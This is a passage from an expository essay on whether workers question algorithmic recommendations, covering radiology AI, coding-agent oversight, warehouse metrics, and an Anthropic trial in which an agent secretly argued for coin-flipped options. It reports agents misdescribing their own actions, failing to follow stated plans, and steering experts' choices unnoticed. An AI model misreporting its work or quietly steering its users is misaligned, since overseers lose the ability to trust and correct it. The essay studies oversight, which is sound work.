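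Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments. The first is whether the tool reduced doctors' uncertainty. Lung radiologists were most afraid of overlooking a nodule, and checking a circled spot is easier than finding it. Breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark did little to help them decide. Bone-age radiologists were not very uncertain until the tool's estimate differed from theirs.

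Time is another likely reason, because an extra minute on each of 100 mammograms would add an hour and forty minutes to a breast radiologist's day. The remaining reason is how much other evidence the doctor could examine, since a CT scan provided far more than a single x-ray, which provided very little.

Each explanation is plausible, but the departments differed in several ways, and three departments are too few to show which difference mattered most. The study found no significant differences in attitudes toward AI, and the bone-age radiologists had been eager to try their tool. Both findings count against the alternative explanation that the lung radiologists simply liked technology more.

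### Engaged and unengaged use

Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung department's practice "engaged augmentation". The doctors related the tool's result to their own evidence and were willing to change their minds. Rejecting a result after examining it is as engaged as accepting it.

Doctors use a tool in an unengaged way when they don't relate its result to their own evidence. They may ignore the tool, as breast radiologists mostly did, or accept its answer without thought. These habits have opposite effects on the diagnosis, but either way the doctors learn nothing from a disagreement with the tool.

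Lebovitz found that some radiologists in the bone-age department picked up a habit from the AI tool. Radiologists there had always reported ages in whole years or as between two years, because the book of standard pictures goes year by year. After the tool arrived, some began to report years and months. One, who had just given an age of 13 years and 4 months, explained, "I guess I've been doing that since the AI started doing it." A colleague objected that nobody knows what 10 years and 1 month looks like. If the colleague is right, no one in the department could check whether the months were correct.

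Another radiologist also left the extra months in some reports, but did so because the difference was small compared with the standard deviation of 28 months. If the tool estimated 14 years and 2 months and the radiologist thought 14 years, the two were close enough. This radiologist reinterpreted the output by treating an exact-looking figure as approximate.

Lebovitz and colleagues go further and argue that unengaged use is essentially automation. That fairly describes accepting every result, but not the breast radiologists, who dismissed most of what the tool marked and so were in effect working without it, apart from an extra click per patient.

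Ignoring a tool can also be sensible. The breast radiologists had seen years of false alarms, and someone who has checked hundreds of marks and found almost nothing has a reason to stop checking. But the vendor updated the tool many times during those years, and Lebovitz noticed that users formed their opinions of a tool early and didn't revise them when its quality changed. A department that decides to ignore a tool should therefore test it again after a major update.

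### How far the hospital evidence goes

We don't know whether the tool made the lung radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term data on patients' health, so they could observe a changed diagnosis but not whether the change was right. In one breast case, the tool had not marked a spot that worried the first radiologist, and a second radiologist later judged the spot benign from new images. The tool may have been right, but only the patient's later health could confirm it. Doctors who often accept a tool's results after careful thought may also adopt its errors.

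The two papers also differ on the lung department. In 2019, after about 500 diagnoses, a third of them with AI, Lebovitz reported that both lung and breast radiologists rarely changed their decision because of a mark. The 2022 article, which draws on about twice as many diagnoses, describes lung radiologists who regularly changed theirs. Further observation may have corrected the first impression. But neither paper counts how often a lung diagnosis changed, so the contrast between departments depends on how the researchers interpreted their notes.

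The count that the 2019 paper does give is hard to interpret. Radiologists corrected the bone-age tool's estimates in over 68 percent of cases, by anything from one month to two and a half years. A one-month correction may reflect only a preference for round numbers.

The hospital was also well funded and had leading specialists, and its tools predate today's language models. The study remains useful for its close description of what checking a result involves.

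### Trying a tool out

A doctor can also investigate a tool by changing its inputs. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Clinicians who hadn't been trained on a tool taught themselves by entering different values and watching the result change. Some tried the tool on invented patients before using it on real ones.

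One clinician said that for an 80-year-old who is fitter than most people of that age, they would enter an age of 70 to see how a more vital patient might respond to the treatment. For example, if the tool estimates a 60 percent chance of success at age 80 and 62 percent at age 70, the patient's fitness hardly matters to the decision. If the estimates are 40 and 65 percent, the decision depends heavily on whether the patient resembles a 70-year-old, which the clinician has to judge.

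The method has risks. If the tool already uses some measure of fitness, lowering the age counts the patient's good health twice. A clinician who wants to treat the patient could also keep changing the inputs until the tool recommends treatment, as some caseworkers did with their checklist. It helps to keep such experiments out of the patient's record and to note the result for the true age alongside the others.

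The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use an output, so they asked about a tool's limits, which patients it suits and how much weight to give it against their own judgment. The AI experts were more inclined to supply technical details and measures of performance. Doctors know the AUC, the ranking measure on which Allegheny's tool scored about 76 percent, but one expert suspected that most of them assume it applies equally to every patient, even though a model may predict well for one group and badly for another.

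Only 8 of the 26 clinicians invited to this study took part, and they are probably keener on AI than most. The researchers interviewed them about what information clinicians need but did not watch them use a tool, so the study shows that some clinicians learn this way but not how common or reliable the practice is.

### Checking an agent that takes many steps

A radiologist checks one result at a time, but a software developer who gives a task to an AI agent may get back changes to dozens of files, made in an order nobody watched. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise such agents.

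Developers did much of their supervising before the agent wrote any code. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and kept a file of standing instructions about the project. They then worked out a plan with the agent, asked it to justify parts of the design, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. This early work resembles a radiologist's first look at a scan, because a developer who has already decided how the program should work can compare the result with that design.

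Developers rarely watched the agent as it worked. The tasks were short, and when an agent went wrong, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it. Developers did most of their checking at the end, and it was tiring. They were reading code they hadn't written, and one spent a long time finding out how to change a font size. Whenever the agent fixed a problem, they also had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

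Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used to save time on this final review.

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They ran tests and took a pass as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Testing is the most defensible of these because developers can run a program to check it, which isn't possible with a family or a patient. But a test catches only the mistakes its author thought of, and if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both. Relying on the agent's plan is weaker, since developers also reported that agents didn't always do what they described. One developer estimated that an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about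 10 percent of the time, and that the wrong ones sounded as confident as the rest.

Workers may read a recommendation carefully without questioning it when they don't know the subject well. One developer reads and approves every line of code because colleagues rely on the developer to know exactly how it works. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Unlike the first developer, the second could not relate the code to their own knowledge.

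Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That may be true, but the study doesn't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. It relied on interviews, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The tasks were also fairly small. Agents now take on much longer tasks, where a quick look at the end is likely to miss more.

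To some extent, developers put more effort into checking when the stakes were higher. They let agents "run wild" on prototypes, as one person put it, and checked more strictly when the code had to fit into a large existing system.

### When workers can't question openly

Unlike the doctors and developers, who could all reject an output, Amazon's warehouse workers mostly couldn't, because the output was a judgment of their own work. Cheon and Erickson followed three online communities of these workers and interviewed 16 people from warehouses in 12 states.

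Workers scan a barcode each time they handle an item, and the system uses the time between scans to calculate how many items they process per hour. If a few minutes pass without a scan, it records "time off task". Workers whose rate is too low can be disciplined or dismissed, and one interviewee said that more than two hours off task meant instant termination.

The workers knew several things that these numbers left out. Conveyors break down, and scanners log people out in the middle of a job. A heavy, awkward item takes longer to handle than a chocolate bar but counts the same. In Schauer's terms, the measure is over-inclusive as a test of idleness, because it counts people who are waiting for a machine as idle.

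A worker can contest the record by explaining the gap to a manager, who can clear it. Interviewees said that some managers accepted an explanation, while others issued a warning for a fault that wasn't the worker's. The worker with the mistaken one-hour break credited a good relationship with management and thought others might have had trouble. Another interviewee said that managers also edited records to make their own figures look better.

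Many workers therefore used what they called tricks. They chose which tasks to do first, changed the order in which they scanned items, or used gaps in the tracking to rest a little longer. They shared these tricks online, where they also learned how the system worked, since managers hadn't always told them.

Cheon and Erickson explain the tricks using the sociologist Michael Burawoy's idea of work games. Burawoy worked in a factory that paid by the piece, where he and the other workers made a game of beating the quota. Winning made dull work bearable and felt like freedom, but it also led them to produce more for the company. Cheon and Erickson argue that the warehouse tricks are similar, because most of them help a worker reach the rate that management wants without challenging the rate itself.

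The comparison is only partly convincing. Burawoy's colleagues made more parts, whereas some warehouse tricks raise the recorded rate without moving more goods, and others give tired people a longer break. Like the altered checklists, though, the tricks hide the fault. If workers offset slow, heavy items with quick, light ones, the record shows a steady rate, and nobody looking at it will see that the target is unfair to people who handle popcorn machines.

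The researchers found little collective action, though they note that Amazon closely monitors attempts to organize. They had no access to the warehouses and recruited people from forums where workers exchange such tips, so we can't tell from the study how many of Amazon's workers use the tips.

### What made questioning possible

In the cases where questioning worked best, people had formed their own judgment before they saw the output. One lung radiologist always turned the tool on last because otherwise "my eyes just pop straight to what they marked". Developers who had agreed on a design could tell when the code departed from it, while the developer who didn't know Go had nothing to compare the code with. But a first judgment can also make people stubborn, as with the Douglas County teams that found fault only with scores they disagreed with.

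People also needed a way to test the output that could prove either them or the algorithm wrong. Earlier scans could show that a circled spot was a real nodule or that it was harmless. The bone-age radiologists were mainly repeating their first judgment when they went back to the x-ray they had just read.

Finally, they had to know what the tool was built to measure and how. Bone-age radiologists learn to rely mainly on the fingers, and they couldn't find out whether the tool gave more weight to the wrist, so they couldn't tell whether a different answer was a mistake or the result of a different method. Some also asked who had supplied the readings used to train it, and one would have trusted it more if these came from specialists who had read thousands of bone ages. Amazon's workers understood their measure quite well but had no authority to act on that knowledge, so many used it to work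 around the system.

The breast radiologists had most of what they needed, including a first opinion, good images, earlier mammograms and a clear idea of what the marks were for. They still dismissed most of the marks because, after years of false alarms, they no longer expected a closer look to change the diagnosis.

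## Why people defer to recommendations and what explanations do

Some workers accept software's answer without questioning it, sometimes without noticing, whereas the breast radiologists mostly ignored their tool. Acceptance is a bigger problem than ignoring the tool for the argument's fourth premise, that workers will question recommendations when they should, because a worker who ignores a tool is still making the decision.

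### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s in research on automated cockpits. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation even though contrary evidence is available. For example, a screener might send an investigator because of a mistaken flag without opening the family's file. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

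Skill may not protect people from errors of omission. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a test in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have searched less carefully wherever it found nothing, though six readers are too few to conclude much.

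Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift toward a number or suggestion they saw first. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

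Professionals are also prone to anchoring. When researchers manipulated the prices on property listings, real estate agents with years of experience anchored to those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features, the neighborhood and their own judgment.

Neither term covers a person who changes their mind for a good reason. A lung radiologist might check a spot the tool has circled against the neighboring scan slices and decide that it is a nodule. The radiologist has agreed with the tool but hasn't deferred to it, because the scan supplied an independent reason. An observer could tell this from deference only if the tool had recommended the opposite, which the radiologist would have rejected and a deferential colleague would have accepted. In ordinary work nobody can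 check this, since each case comes with only one recommendation.

### A trial that set an agent's opinions by coin flip

An experimenter can test whether people defer to a recommendation by choosing the recommendation at random. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with an AI agent in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the agent's maker. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

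The participants were fifty professional analysts who practiced causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a program or treatment. Each spent about an hour on a report for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board was deciding whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. It would extend the service if the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but it hadn't defined productivity.

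The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. To reach a recommendation, they had to make four choices, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. The table lists the choices and how often analysts chose the agent's option, as reported in 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account.

| Choice | The two options | Followed the agent |
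|---|---|---|
| **Measure of productivity** | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| **Weight of each farm** | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count more | 90% |
| **Method of comparison** | Compare changes since farms enrolled, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| **Farms covered** | Only the farms that enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

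Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. For example, if farms with an adviser spend 5 percent more and harvest 5 percent more, their yield per hectare rises by 5 percent, which clears the board's threshold, but their yield per dollar doesn't change.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent favored. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the choice and make the best honest case for that option. The instructions forbade falsifying data and allowed the agent to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

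Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

Some of those analysts would have picked the same option anyway, and a short calculation removes them. Let *f* be the share of choices in which the analyst goes whichever way the agent leans. In the remaining choices the analyst has a fixed preference, which matches the coin flip half the time by luck. The analysts then agree with the agent in

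*f* + (1 − *f*)/2

of all choices. This equals 0.86 when *f* is 0.72. Herdagdelen and colleagues reach the same figure by comparing how often analysts chose an option when the agent was for it and when the agent was against it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 percent. If we assume that nobody contradicted the agent out of spite, then in about seven choices out of ten the analyst would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way.

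### Analysts who already had a view

KIberblick reports that the agent gave its view first in 77 percent of the choices, so most analysts had not yet expressed an opinion that it could change. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

KIberblick's journalist compares this to anchoring, in which whoever speaks first at a meeting sets the terms of the discussion. The comparison fits the choices where the agent spoke first. But in 38 choices, the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Anchoring would have led these analysts to keep their first preference, but they changed their minds 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 percent when it agreed.

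One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued against two of the plan's choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

So the order in which people speak can't be the whole explanation. These analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, or they may have thought arguing wasn't worth the effort. Herdagdelen and colleagues say the trial can't distinguish the two. It does show that the arguments didn't help analysts tell the options apart, because analysts usually accepted whichever case they heard, whether it was for yield per hectare or yield per dollar. By the test of the opposite recommendation, they were deferring to the agent even if they sincerely believed its arguments.

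The estimate for analysts with a prior view is less precise than the overall one. If the coin split the 38 choices about evenly, the estimate compares 11 or 12 changes of mind in one group with only one in the other. A difference that large is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

### How analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire that asked why they had picked each option over the alternative. They couldn't look back at their conversation with the agent. Most correctly remembered what they had chosen. When explaining their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. The final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, according to 52 percent of the analysts.

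The 15 percent figure is less damning than it looks because the questionnaire asked for reasons, and an analyst who was convinced that yield per hectare is the better measure could honestly give that reason without saying where it came from. As far as we know, the analysts weren't hiding anything, but a manager who read their answers would take them for the analysts' own reasoning. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence.

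Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices were also about as confident in their results as those who departed from it at least once. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on the result), the first group averaged 71 and the second 73. An employer who asked analysts to flag the reports they felt unsure about would therefore not find the ones in which the agent had made every choice.

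### The final recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned opinion about the final recommendation, which had a weaker direct influence on analysts. When the agent favored extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favored ending it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). If the agent's opinion made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7 percent of the time, so we can't rule out that there was no effect.

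By that stage, however, the analysts had little left to decide. The earlier coin flips had largely determined whether their estimate was above or below the board's threshold. The researchers could correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service knowing only which side the agent had taken on each of the four analytical choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The researchers hadn't planned this test in advance, so it deserves less weight than the 86 percent figure, but it suggests that a worker can have the final say and still have little control over the result. A supervisor who checks only the last step, as many sign-off procedures do, would miss the earlier steps, where the agent had more influence than it did at the end.

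### How far the trial can be trusted

Researchers register their plans before collecting data so that they can't choose a method of analysis after seeing which one gives an impressive result. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered theirs after the first 17 analysts had started. This matters little for the main finding, because an effect of 72 points, with opinions assigned at random, is far too large to come from a convenient choice of method. It matters more for a borderline result such as the effect on the final recommendation.

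The instructions to the agent are a more serious limitation. Ordinary agents aren't told to argue for one side of every choice, and an agent that mentioned both options in passing would presumably have less influence. But ordinary agents aren't neutral either, since the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs when the researchers assigned it no opinions. Analysts at different firms who use this agent would therefore hear arguments for the same options, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warned about this kind of false consensus.

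The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. An adviser with twenty years' experience of cooperatives might have had firm views about yield per hectare and case-specific information that the agent lacked. Almost a third of the participants had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although with 50 people the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

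The participants also had less reason than usual to resist the agent's recommendations, because the board was fictional and couldn't ask them a year later why the service had failed. Real analysts can lose a client, which might make them more careful, or might make them glad to have the agent's arguments ready.

### Fewer serious mistakes with the agent

Another 11 analysts did the same task without the agent. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used it found serious flaws in the method or code of 6 of these 11 reports (55 percent), compared with 3 of the 50 reports (6 percent) by analysts with the agent. The median time to finish was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it.

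This gap is large, but the 11 analysts chose to work without the agent rather than being assigned by the coin flip, so they may differ from the others in skill or in how much effort they wanted to put into the study. With so few of them, a handful of weak analysts could also account for much of the difference. Part of the benefit is probably real, since current agents are good at catching coding errors, but we can't tell how big it is from this comparison.

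If both findings are correct, the agent improved the parts of the analysts' work that have right answers, but the analysts also deferred to it on many decisions without a right answer. This is a problem for people who hope to leave calculation to software and judgment to experts, because those are the decisions they would reserve for the experts.

### When neither option is wrong

As Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, over-reliance is possible only where there is a right answer, and none of the four choices had one. An analyst who took the agent's advice made no mistake, whether the advice was to measure yield per hectare or yield per dollar. The 86 percent figure is therefore not a rate of over-reliance.

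One can defend the analysts on these grounds. If two options are equally good and the agent has already prepared one, a long argument wastes the client's money. People sensibly accept a colleague's choice of restaurant for the same reason.

The defense works for choices that affect little else. The analysts' choices determined whether farms would keep a service, and the options were equally good only statistically. A cooperative whose members are short of land would naturally measure yield per hectare, while one whose members are in debt would care more about yield per dollar. The board hadn't decided what it wanted, just as Hart's town council hadn't decided about toy cars. Somebody had to make the board's aim more definite, and in the trial this was done by tossing a coin.

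We can still ask whether the analyst responsible for a choice actually made it. One sign is that the choice doesn't depend on which side the agent took. Another is that the analyst can say why a competent colleague would have chosen differently. An analyst who agrees with the agent every time could still show both signs. They also fit how organizations use expert reports, since an expert's signature is supposed to mean that the expert exercised independent judgment.

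The fourth premise does badly by this standard. Analysts neither took a side nor asked about the alternative in two fifths of the choices, even though the choice could decide the outcome. But the trial tested only one way of working with an agent, and the study of lung radiologists shows that people don't defer in every setting.

### Whether explanations help

Many people expect explanations to solve the problem by helping workers spot bad recommendations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

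Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those without AI. They were also 19 percent more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Adding rationales made people rely on the AI more but did not improve their decisions, so the rationales seem to have persuaded people to follow bad recommendations about as effectively as sound ones. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the rationales led evaluators to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

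The evaluators responded to how persuasive a rationale was and whether it was consistent across the criteria for judging an idea. Neither quality is worth much as evidence unless right recommendations have it more often than wrong ones. Suppose software is right 80 percent of the time, so that the odds in favor of any one recommendation are 4 to 1. Bayes' rule says that after reading a convincing rationale, we should multiply those odds by

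*P*(convincing | right) / *P*(convincing | wrong).

If 90 percent of rationales are convincing whether or not the recommendation is right, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, even though the reader feels surer. If only 30 percent of the rationales for wrong recommendations are convincing, the ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92 percent. When a language model can write a fluent case for either side of a question, as the agent in the Anthropic trial did, the ratio for questions of that kind is probably close to 1.

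Research at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, seems to contradict Lane and colleagues, because its employees accepted recommendations less often when they could see the reasons. Brown summarizes the research, by DeStefano, Kellogg and two co-authors, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Tapestry's staff decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of these decisions, they received advice from a simple formula, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received advice from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and whose workings they couldn't follow.

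Staff accepted the opaque model's advice more often than the simple formula's. When the formula recommended something surprising, they tried to work out why, settled on an explanation, and overruled it. Suppose a store sold 10, 10 and then 20 handbags over three weeks. A formula that gives the latest week half the weight forecasts 15. An employee can see that the last week raised the forecast, conclude that a single large customer must have caused the jump, and send only 10. The employee understands the calculation, but that customer may not exist. When the formula and the opaque model performed about equally well, overruling the formula led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

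The comparison didn't isolate the effect of transparency. Staff knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and DeStefano and colleagues think this knowledge, combined with the difficulty of questioning the model, raised acceptance. Staff also had a legitimate reason to doubt the formula, which ignored holidays.

The two findings don't conflict, because "explanation" means something different in each. A written rationale is an argument that the recommendation is correct, and readers who have no counterargument tend to agree. A visible formula only shows how the number was produced, which readers can dispute. At Tapestry, staff made up their own reasons for rejecting the advice. Both kinds of explanation changed how often people agreed, but neither helped them judge when to agree.

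Knowing the mechanism helps only if the worker can test the objection it suggests. The employee who suspects that one customer made a large purchase could check the receipts. If they show a single purchase of 10 handbags, the employee has information the formula lacks and should overrule it. At Tapestry, the trouble began when people accepted a plausible explanation without testing it, as the Douglas County teams did when they blamed high scores on criminal records that the model didn't use.

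Some explanations do improve decisions, as a list of the algorithm's inputs did in Balakrishnan and colleagues' forecasting experiments. Workers can use such a list only to see where to look for something the algorithm missed. It contains no argument for the recommendation and little from which workers could construct a story.

Asking the software to justify its output is less promising. Randazzo and colleagues (2026) describe chatbots that defended their output when consultants tried to validate it. A consultant who challenges a figure may receive a longer and more confident argument for it, and could easily mistake that for a successful check. The reply comes from the same source as the original claim, so it adds evidence only if it leads to something the consultant can look up, such as a contract or a set of accounts.

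### Measures for the individual worker

Several proposals try to reduce deference by changing what a worker sees and when. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option, but they tested neither idea. Turner thinks an analyst can get some of the benefit today by writing standing instructions for the agent to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

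Recording one's own view first has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence suggests a limited benefit. In the 38 choices where analysts in the Anthropic trial had already taken a side, the agent's opinion changed the outcome about 53 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent overall. The gap might be due to the prior view, to the kind of analyst who speaks up early, or to chance, since the sample is small. Even if the prior view caused the whole gap, the agent's opinion still changed the outcome in more than half of those choices. However, a written view does let a reviewer see later where the analyst changed course and ask why.

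*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a more direct test. It asked 199 people to choose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from an AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Compared with showing the advice and an explanation, these measures reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. Participants disliked the most effective versions the most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Similar measures could therefore be unpopular in a workplace, and might be least helpful to the workers who most need them.

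Forced pauses also take time, which a breast radiologist with 100 patients a day can hardly spare. An analyst with four important choices to make would lose only two minutes to 30-second pauses. It makes sense to reserve pauses for the few decisions that can change the result. Workers can also let a pause pass without thinking about the decision, so the employer would have to give them a task, such as writing down the best reason to choose differently, and count it as part of the job.

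Showing both sides would remove the advantage that the agent in the trial gained by arguing for only one. In the closest study, by Xu and colleagues, participants saw a model's two most likely answers and became little better at catching its mistakes. But those questions had right answers. On a judgment call, a second argument is meant to help the analyst see that there is a choice, and nobody appears to have measured how well it does that.

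In a data analysis, the analyst can also have an agent run every combination of choices, which doesn't depend on the analyst resisting anyone's influence. Four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 analyses. If 15 of them put the gain above the board's threshold, it hardly matters who made the choices. If only 7 do, the recommendation depends on those choices, and the analyst can ask the board which measure of productivity it cares about. But this covers only the choices somebody has noticed, and an analyst who lets the agent list them may never learn about a fifth choice.

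## What a workplace must provide for questioning to happen

Workers need time to write down their own view before seeing the software's, or to pause and look for a reason to choose differently, and employers control how much time they have. The argument's fifth premise is that employers and the law can secure the conditions for questioning, but the part about employers has had little direct testing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked part of AI oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues add that most research on oversight consists of conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial tasks. We therefore have good reasons to think that several of the conditions below matter, but few measurements of how much.

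### Time for each case

An employer limits questioning when it sets the caseload. Suppose an insurance company gives a claims handler 60 claims a day, each with a recommendation. If an ordinary claim takes 5 minutes, the 60 claims take 300 of the 420 minutes in a seven-hour day, which leaves 120 minutes for closer checks. At 15 minutes per check, the handler can make 8. If a quarter of the recommendations look doubtful, 7 of those 15 don't get a closer check.

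In general, someone who spends *a* minutes on each of *n* cases, and *b* more minutes on the share *d* that look doubtful, can finish within *T* minutes only if

*n*(*a* + *db*) ≤ *T*.

Here each claim takes 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 8.75 minutes on average, so a handler can process 48 claims a day. The company would have to hire a quarter more handlers to process the same number of claims. If it doesn't, the easiest way for a handler to finish 60 claims a day is to doubt fewer recommendations.

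Checking an agent can take much longer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who received 20 such answers a day would need ten hours to read the logs.

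A reviewer could check that answer with a list of birthplaces and a map instead of the log. But a wrong method doesn't always show up in the result, and when it wouldn't, the reviewer needs the log.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents now produce steps and results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Their position paper relies on earlier research and developers' own accounts, so it doesn't measure how far reviewers fall behind.

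Their proposals include breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long reviews among several people. Breaks may restore attention, but they also leave less time for reviews. Two other proposals save time by reducing the number of reviews. An employer can let the agent take harmless actions without permission, or have it present related changes together.

The amount of review that software needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. An employer who compared only accuracy would overlook this difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

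The same paper describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not reveal them. More time would have helped only if they had known what to look for.

### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

Even a worker with enough time to question a recommendation needs a reason to do so. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argued in a 2025 paper that providing this reason becomes more expensive as software improves. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes Bastani and Cachon's result.

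In this version, software gives a wrong answer with probability *p*. A worker can copy the answer or check it, and more effort spent checking makes the worker more likely to catch a mistake. The employer can't observe the effort, so it pays according to whether the final answer is right. The worker cares only about pay and effort, and the employer can't fine the worker.

We can see the result in a simplified case with a single kind of check. It costs the worker effort worth *c* and catches a mistake with probability *q*. Suppose the employer pays a bonus *R* for each right answer. The check changes the worker's bonus only if the software is wrong and the worker notices, which happens with probability *pq*. The worker therefore checks only if *pqR* is at least *c*, or

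*R* ≥ *c* / (*pq*).

The table shows the bonus needed if a check costs the worker $1 of effort and catches 80 percent of mistakes.

| Software's error rate | Bonus needed for each right answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 |
| 1% | $125 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 |

Nearly every answer is right, so the employer pays the bonus nearly every time. With an error rate of 1 percent, a check that takes $1 of effort costs the employer about $125. The check prevents a mistake in 0.8 percent of cases, so it is worthwhile for the employer only if a mistake costs more than about $15,600. It would be worth the worker's effort if a mistake cost more than $125, so a rational firm drops a worthwhile check whenever a mistake costs between $125 and about $15,600.

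According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a firm in this position may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. Athey, Bryan and Gans reached a similar conclusion with an earlier model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In that model, a firm that wants a person to make an effort may invest less in the AI's reliability, and may even adopt an AI that could be biased.

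Some experimental evidence suggests that good software makes people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The fact-checking study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), also found that people made less effort when they saw a confident prediction.

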